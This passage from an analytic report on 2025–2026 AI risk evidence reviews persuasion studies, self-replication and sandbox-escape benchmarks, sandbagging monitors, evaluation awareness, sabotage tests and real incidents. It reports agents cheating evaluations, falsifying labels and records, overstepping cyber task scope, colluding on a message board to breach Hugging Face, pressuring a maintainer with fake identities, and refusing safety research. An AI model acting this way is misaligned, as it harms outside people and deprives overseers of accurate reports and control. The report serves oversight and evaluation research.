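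The advantage still matters, since nobody running a propaganda chatbot would slow down its typing. But the result is limited evidence about human experts, because debaters and canvassers normally work by talking, and the experiment made them type. They might do much better face to face, where a listener can't skim 300 words in a few seconds.

It also makes a steep trend in persuasion less likely, because models could already write quickly in 2023. The two studies don't show a clear rise. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points in the first study, and AI averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments of the second. The issues, instructions and control groups differed, so the two-point gap is weak evidence of a rise.

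In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise, because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two increases is more certain, at 11 to 18 pence. It is less clear whether people would be as generous with money they had earned, or would spend ten minutes chatting with a charity's bot without being paid.

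Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation shortly before a vote could therefore matter, but lasting influence would probably require people to talk to the same system repeatedly.

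### Persuasion and misinformation

In an AISI survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used AI to look up election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, which AISI equates to 13% of eligible voters. AISI then ran randomised trials that compared AI with ordinary web search. Persuasive models make many false claims, but using AI in these trials increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation, by almost exactly the same amount as web search did.

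This doesn't conflict with the persuasion experiments, because people in the trials were looking for information, while the models in the experiments were instructed to win an argument. The same model could inform people in one setting and mislead them in the other, and users seem unlikely to notice the difference. In the 2026 study, whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship with the share of the partner's claims that were false. AISI warns that other studies have found larger effects of AI on belief in misinformation, so the question is still open.

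## Tests of self-replication, sandbagging and unauthorised action

In persuasion experiments and most cyber and biology tests, researchers tell the model what to do, so the results show what it can do but give little evidence of its inclination, or what it does unasked. A model may be able to sabotage research and never do so, or it may try to break out of a test and fail.

Judging whether people could lose control of an AI system takes evidence of both its abilities and its inclinations. A tester can show that a model has an ability by asking it to do something and watching it succeed. To study inclination, the tester has to give the model an opportunity to misbehave without suggesting it, and then hope that the model acts as it would outside a test.

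### Self-replication

A model self-replicates if it copies itself to another computer and keeps running there. AISI uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test the skills this would take. Its tasks cover obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and computing power, starting a copy, and keeping access to the machine. In one task the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

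AISI tracks 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, which means the odds of success grew at least 28-fold in about two and a half years.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to start a copy of themselves and keep it running. This is probably because the early stages resemble ordinary web tasks, whereas the later ones require a lot of technical work on an unfamiliar machine. This unevenness matters because a real attempt, like an attack on a cyber range, would need every stage to succeed. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would get through all of them 13% of the time. If it had a 90% chance at two stages and 30% at the other two,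 the average would still be 60%, but it would get through all four only 7% of the time.

The tasks are also simplified, and a real attempt would have to go unnoticed. AISI therefore thought in December 2025 that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. It also had no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously. Models have since become far better at related skills, such as taking over simulated company networks, so the 2025 scores probably understate what late-2026 models can do. AISI has also built SandboxEscapeBench, a separate benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their closed test environments.

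### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test, would undermine most of the capability results in the earlier sections. The trend line would be too low, and a company could release a dangerous model without the right safeguards.

AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier. Other research found that models can do badly on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when the company pushed it to evade monitoring.

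There is much less evidence that models sandbag without being told to than that they can. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model that reasoned in writing about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, models noticed the evaluation and acted differently.

How reassuring this is depends on what share of cases the monitor caught. If it caught every case and the transcripts were independent, finding none in 2,700 would put the true rate below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence. If it caught only one case in ten, the limit would be about 1.1%. The search would also have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its intention, and it covered only models up to 2025.

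AISI has tried detecting sandbagging with monitors, which read what the model writes, and with probes, which are classifiers trained to recognise signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. On small models, probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while monitors got worse as tasks got harder. Both lost accuracy on a larger model with a more complex task.

Sandbagging is hard to detect partly because it looks like an honest mistake, and models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks. Suppose a model sandbags in one run in a thousand, and a monitor catches 80% of these cases but raises a false alarm in 5% of normal runs. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would then be real, so a tester would have to investigate about 60 alarms to find one case. That is feasible for a few thousand transcripts but probably not for every test of every model.

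Checks of this kind may also become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies increasingly use their models for research on AI safety, so a model that secretly sabotaged this work could do a lot of damage. AISI tests for this by simulating an AI company in which the model works as a research assistant. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests of four models in scenarios that varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, the model's autonomy and whether the model faced replacement. None of the four sabotaged the research, but two often refused to help.

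A refusal is much less worrying than sabotage, because the researcher can see it and use another model. Refusals can still delay safety work, and they limit what the test can show, because a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it.

AISI expanded the tests in April 2026 and ran them on four Claude models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) describes a second test, which gives the model a task where sabotage has already begun and checks whether the model continues it. This addition is useful because a model that never starts sabotage by itself might still continue it, for example after taking over a task from another agent.

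When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, it again found no unprompted sabotage and very few refusals. But Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found some misbehaviour in a simulated research task about model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that people should protect. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. When answering some follow-up questions, Astra repeated false claims to a human or held back corrections. It produced no false labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI systems.

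If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, as it did with Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no false labels. So finding no sabotage in a modest number of runs rules out frequent sabotage, but not a rate that would matter a great deal over millions of uses.

The apparent improvement, from 36% to 0.17%, is large. But Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because it had only three days to test the model and the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

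### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% during a single OpenAI training run. Later measurements, which compare different models, also show an upward trend.

| Setting | Lower rate | Higher rate |
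|---|---|---|
| One OpenAI training run, 2025 | 2% | 20.6% |
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, 2026 | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) | 41.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OpenAI's replays of its staff's coding tasks, 2026 | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The rows don't form a trend line, because awareness of being tested depends heavily on how artificial the test looks. At its highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. The rate was only 0.76% in the original conversations that OpenAI replayed, though those came from a mix of models.

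A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens every behavioural test, because such tests are useful only if the model behaves the same way elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9%. A successor with the same inclinations that recognises 60% of them would score 4%. Measured misbehaviour would fall by more than half, even though behaviour in real use had not changed.

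Testers can't simply correct for this, because they only see the awareness that a model puts into words. Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so its true rate of awareness may be higher. Tests of serious misbehaviour may be affected most, because an unguarded password or an easy way to cheat looks like a trap. Awareness can also make a model behave worse in tests, if it is careless because it thinks nothing is at stake.

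OpenAI's replays are one attempt to get around the problem. The company took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had both models produce the next turn. A language model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. Astra's total was 53% lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When OpenAI excluded all cases in which either model mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%.

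This is better evidence than most because the models' stated awareness does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could. The reduction was also uneven, as Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

The replays were fairly realistic. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and it mistook the simulated one for real 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Souly similarly found that models could not reliably distinguish AISI's simulated research work from real use. But an agent that can explore its surroundings may find many more clues than a transcript contains. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some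 of the institute's research.

### Opposite results for the same two models

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would go beyond the scope of a cyber security task, and they ranked the two models in opposite orders. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says Sol exceeded its authorised scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. A few weeks later, AISI reported that Astra had completed unrequested attacks in 29.2% of its simulated runs and Sol in 6.3%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that an older model, GPT-5.5, completed no such attacks.

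OpenAI's test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI planted a second copy of the flag in a separate service within the test's infrastructure. Stealing that copy takes considerable effort, and the model is not authorised to attack the service. The test measures whether a model that keeps failing at its task will take an unauthorised shortcut.

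In AISI's test, the model also faces a difficult cyber task after earlier attempts have failed, but here it appears to have internet access by accident. The forbidden option is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people build into their own products. Other language models simulated all the websites, developers and tools, so the attacks reached no real people.

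| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | A planted service next to the task | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| Safeguards | No production safeguards | Cyber classifiers switched off |
| What the rate counts | Substantial attacks on the planted service | Completed supply-chain attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Scoring may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI counted attacks whether or not they succeeded, but AISI's headline figure counts only completed ones. A model that tried just as often but was worse at hacking would get a lower rate in AISI's test, so the 29.2% reflects both inclination to attack and hacking ability. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than the older models did. Safeguards don't explain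 the disagreement, because both organisations tested the models without the usual protection against cyber misuse.

Awareness of being tested could have pushed the two results in opposite directions. A model that suspects a trap has a reason to leave the planted service alone, which would lower its rate in OpenAI's test. In AISI's test, awareness would raise the rate if a model that believes the internet is simulated thinks attacking it harms nobody. Astra often considered in its reasoning that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation.

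Neither half of this explanation is certain. Astra's reasoning about OpenAI's test was mostly about whether the task was impossible, while Sol also reasoned about the trap itself, so it isn't clear that Astra scored 0% by spotting the trap. As for AISI's test, models from other companies have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their scope in real incidents. A model that attacks only what it believes is fake is still dangerous if it is often wrong about what is fake.

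The instructions also had a large effect. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when AISI's instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% comes from AISI's pre-release results. AISI later published a figure of 29.2%, presumably because it changed the test or the scoring in between. The clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks, but 0.4% is not a small rate for a model that millions of people use.

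In AISI's test, Astra was more careful than the older models in one respect. It often asked for permission, which they never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Many human supervisors would have refused, so the test may overstate how often Astra would attack under close supervision. The test better represents an agent working unattended.

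OpenAI's result is good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to attack a service close to its task when it gets stuck. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and says it did not train Astra on similar traps, although the training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra, the newer model, also did better on two further tests that OpenAI built after training had finished. In one, Sol tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, Sol carried on past warnings, such as an access-denied message, in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

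AISI's result supports a different claim, that Astra is more likely than Sol to carry out a long attack on outsiders when its instructions are vague and the internet seems open. Both this claim and OpenAI's can be true, because an agent can respect the boundaries it meets in everyday work and still misjudge an unusual situation. A score of zero on two planted services doesn't justify the launch announcement's description of Astra as OpenAI's "most aligned model". The system card is more careful and says that the zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

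The danger that AISI simulated has also occurred in practice. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

### Cheating and measured scores

A model can also go beyond its task in a capability test, which mainly makes the score misleading. AISI counts any action outside the scope of the task as cheating, whether or not the model intends to deceive. For example, a model might exploit a weakness in the test environment to get the flag. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked had attempted to cheat in its cyber evaluations, and The Decoder gives the rates for five of them.

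| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI found no clear link between capability and the rate of cheating, and the most recent OpenAI model in the table did not cheat most often. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences among the OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

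These rates limit how much cheating can have inflated the scores. If every run with cheating counted as a success and would otherwise have failed, Sol's success rate on these tests would be 12.6 points too high and Mythos Preview's 7.8 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because some attempts at cheating fail and some models would have solved the task anyway. Cheating on this scale can't account for a rise from under 9% to about 50% on apprentice-level tasks, but it could easily change the order of two rival models.

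The effect may be larger on the hardest tasks, where a model that can't find a legitimate solution has the most to gain from cheating. If a quarter of the tasks were very hard and Sol cheated only on those, its overall rate of 12.6% would mean that it cheated in about half of its attempts at them. Claims that a model is the first to solve some kind of task depend on these attempts, so evaluators need to read the transcripts before they announce a milestone. Cheating is also the reason METR has three different time horizons for Sol.

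Sol's rate of unauthorised action was 6.3% in AISI's simulation, 12.6% in its capability tests and 48% in OpenAI's test with the planted flag. OpenAI chose problems on which models were likely to get stuck, so a higher rate there is to be expected. None of these rates measures how often the model oversteps in general, and measuring a trend in unauthorised action requires running the same test on each generation of models.

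Even using the same test for every model might not make the trend reliable. CyberScoop notes that the problem could get worse even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because newer models may cheat more effectively. More of their attempts would then count as successes, and scores would rise faster than what models can do without cheating. Testers would also find the cheating harder to spot, and asking the models wouldn't solve this because they don't reliably admit to it.

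## Incidents during testing and use

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies and tried to deceive real people while developers or government testers were evaluating them. In a simulated test, a model may have recognised that nobody could get hurt, but these targets were real. However, nobody designed these events as experiments. They have no control group, mistakes shaped the conditions, and much of the public evidence comes from the organisations that made those mistakes.

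### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym hacking benchmark. The agents were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

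Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. On 19 July, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They could already produce the flags, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they sought records of other runs on Hugging Face to help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

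OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees about the scorer but also calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver". Both accounts could be right if agents first went looking for solutions and then kept going because of the scorer. OpenAI's figures also support the link with impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved made up 22% of the 898-task benchmark but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

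METR's account of the agents' motive is less certain than its count of the agents involved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse them. It made errors that they did not catch for some time. Agents had also falsified the record of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small trials of this. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

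Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to notice the problem earlier. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on 20 July. Hugging Face had already reported on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

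### AISI's testing incident

AISI had its own incident later that month, while comparing two cyber ranges. It ran seven models on the ranges a total of 122 times. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

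In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, after it had gone on for three days.

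The rate of ten in 122 runs (8.2%) is an average over very different models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

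If AISI had run all seven models equally often and each had misbehaved at its observed rate, the average rate would have been about 3.4%. The absence of misbehaviour in the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe, since each had only about nine runs. The usual margins of error would be too narrow here because they are calculated for independent runs. Some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones, so misbehaviour in one run could lead to misbehaviour in another.

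The 8% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because most people don't ask an agent to hack into a network, and the public versions of these models have safeguards that AISI had switched off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. These conditions probably raised the rate, but they don't fully explain it, because some agents went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

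The rate in ordinary use is therefore probably far lower, but we can't estimate how much lower from the 122 runs. Even a rate ten thousand times lower would mean about eight such runs per million.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked real people

In October, UK AISI published a second analysis, this time of the model's behaviour. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats the incident as partly a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or stay within its limits.

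*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it often concluded that the people were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for this.

Two findings count against the explanation that the model was simply confused. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks didn't fall when the researchers edited the summary of the model's earlier work to make it clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model's bad arguments also always favoured the conclusion that the targets were simulated, whereas ordinary confusion should produce mistakes in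 both directions.

The targets in these experiments were simulated, though, so the model's conclusion was correct even when its reasons were bad. The original incident is important because Mythos 5 made the same claim about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says nothing is real. Their advice also applies to AISI's September simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks.

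Mythos 5 seems to be an extreme case. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, so the tendency isn't unique to Mythos 5.

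### Other disclosures in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents from its own cyber tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the first three to April or later, and Anthropic found the oldest incident last.

| Model | Event | Disclosure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
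| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | 30 July | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | 30 July | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | April or later | 30 July | Broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised they were real |

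The same outside company built all four tests, and in each case a configuration mistake connected the model to the internet. The four incidents are therefore closer to one mistake with several results than to independent failures.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and admits that it should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed. This is a good reason to treat any company's first account of an incident as provisional.

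Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI were also among the companies that disclosed undesired behaviour by agents in the months before late October, according to The Indian Express. Kumari mentions an incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark.

### What simulations had missed

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the rules. The incidents prompted it to build one. In this simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. A simulation could therefore have revealed the problem before the incidents occurred.

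The Hugging Face breach involved behaviour that tests of single agents can't measure, since a model that behaves well alone might still follow a group. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were inclined to help other agents.

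Real attacks also involve defenders, whom AISI's cyber ranges lack. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. However, the agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from one server to administrative access in several parts of its infrastructure. This was one attack on one company, but it suggests that a competent security team can stop agents like these but too late to keep them from taking data.

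Causes are hard to identify from real incidents because nobody can change one condition while holding the others fixed. Anthropic and AISI both had to return to simulations to find out what affected the model's behaviour.

### A case of deliberate misuse

No one had told the agents in these cases to attack anyone outside the test. Deliberate misuse is a separate risk, because a model that never goes beyond its instructions could still help a criminal who gives it harmful ones.

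Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to trusted organisations because the model is so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In April 2026, the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that unauthorised users had gained access to it through a third-party contractor. SC Media, citing Bloomberg News, writes that a handful of people were involved and that they went on to test unreleased Anthropic models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the breach had stayed within the contractor's systems.

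Neither account describes an attack by the group using the model. The case is therefore good evidence that limiting access to a model doesn't always keep people out, but not evidence of how much damage they could do with it. Misuse is also harder to document than the agents' incidents, because criminals don't publish their transcripts and victims may not know that AI was involved.

### Why a count of incidents is not a trend in risk

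Nearly all these disclosures came in the second half of 2026. This was probably partly because the models had become more capable, but the number of known incidents also depends on several things other than how dangerous the agents are.

The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists everything that happened in AISI's test as one incident, while AISI counts 10 runs or 19 actions. The Hugging Face breach could count as one attack, or as 700 if each agent that took part is counted separately.

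Calculating a rate also requires the number of runs in which an incident could have happened, which is usually unknown. AISI's count of 122 is a rare exception. For the Hugging Face breach, if "tens of thousands" of agents means between 20,000 and 100,000, then about 0.7% to 3.5% joined the attack. Among agents already active on the message board, over 90% joined.

Anthropic's numbers vary even more. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access during a cyber test, and found three incidents covering six runs, or about one run in 23,500. After coming across a fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. That is about one run in 69 million. Both rates are correct, but the second includes a vast number of runs in which the model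 had no internet access and no reason to attack anything.

The number of runs is also likely to change over time. If companies did ten times as many agent runs in a year and had five times as many incidents, the risk per run would have halved. The total harm could still be five times as large, so the incident count would be useful for planning for the damage but misleading about whether models behave better.

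Companies also began to look harder for incidents. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR, and published it in September. On a chart by date of disclosure, the incident appears about eight months late and adds to the apparent surge. After the July breach, OpenAI likewise reconstructed much of what its agents had done in May and June. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, or it may not have searched its logs.

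The same problem will affect any future decline in incidents. Since the summer, AISI has restricted its agents' internet access, and OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym after the breach. Both changes should reduce incidents even if the models' tendencies stay the same. To show whether a decline came from better models or tighter controls, companies would need to publish how many runs they searched, what access the agents had and which safeguards were on, along with the incidents themselves.

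## How well safeguards hold and how soon open-weight models catch up

The models in AISI's July incident ran without the filters that protect their public versions. The harm people can do with a capable model therefore depends on whether its safeguards hold and how soon they can get an equally capable model without safeguards. The easiest way is to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and remove the safeguards from.

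### The effort it takes to get past safeguards

Developers usually protect closed models in layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate monitoring models that block harmful answers, and ban users who keep trying. AISI tests these layers by attacking them. A jailbreak is an attack that succeeds, and a universal jailbreak is one that works for a range of harmful requests.

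By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model, because a weakness was already public. Another, released six months later, took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop such an attack.

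The second model was much better protected, but two models are too few to show whether safeguards are improving generally or these two products just differ. If the effort grew fortyfold every six months, an expert would need about 280 hours six months later and over 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, six months after that. AISI also found that simple, widely available attacks still worked on some very recent models. If it had picked one of those as the second model, the comparison would have shown no progress.

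Expert hours are also a rough measure. They depend on the testers' skill and luck, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness. The test also counts any answer that breaks the developer's rules, even if it is wrong or a novice couldn't use it.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If computers do more of the work of finding jailbreaks, the hours people spend on it may become a poor measure of how hard a system is to attack.

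### Why more capable models aren't safer by default

The strength of safeguards varies by topic and between companies, even for models released at about the same time. AISI found one model's safeguards much harder to get past on biological misuse, where companies have added special monitoring, than on other topics. Misuse is easier to block on topics with few legitimate uses, because a strict filter stops fewer harmless questions. Most people who ask how to find a flaw in a program have a good reason, so cyber attacks are harder to filter without blocking legitimate requests.

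AISI found only a weak relationship between how capable models are and how hard they are to trick. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. A straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in attack success rates (R-squared = 0.097). Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in guessing its attack success rate by only about 5%, since √(1 − 0.097) is 0.95.

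The models also had very different defences, which could hide an effect of capability on robustness. AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, which would explain the large differences between companies and topics. If that is right, safeguards will improve mainly where companies put in that effort.

Open-weight models are the hardest to safeguard. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor them, ban them or fix weaknesses in their copies, and they can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. In AISI's 2026 cyber tests, the safeguards of open models hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got around its refusals.

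A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins and left other abilities largely intact. But the protection might not survive fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can do.

### How to measure the lag

The lag of open-weight models is the time an open model takes to match a closed model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a lag of 3.4 months. The best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A lag can only be measured once an open model has matched the score, so nobody could know then how long open models would take to reach 60.

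In 2025, AISI calculated two lags for open-weight models using the Artificial Analysis index and METR's time horizons. Epoch AI has measured the lag with the ECI, its combined score for many benchmarks.

| Source | Models covered | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| AISI | Up to late 2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 4 months |
| AISI | Up to late 2025 | METR's time horizons | At most 8 months |
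| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | April to June 2026 | Cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement is over when one model counts as having matched another. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the closed frontier wasn't significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resamples the benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. The open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

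This rule favors open models. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on the central estimates Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But under the rule, Kimi K2.6 counts as having matched Gemini 3 Pro if it scores higher in just one sample in twenty, which would shorten the measured lag. Noisier data would shorten it further. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

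The stricter figure seems more accurate. Open models were 8 ECI points behind on average in early 2026 (90% interval: 7 to 11), and the frontier has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so the gap amounts to more than six months of progress. Epoch says even its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models.

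### One model with five different lags

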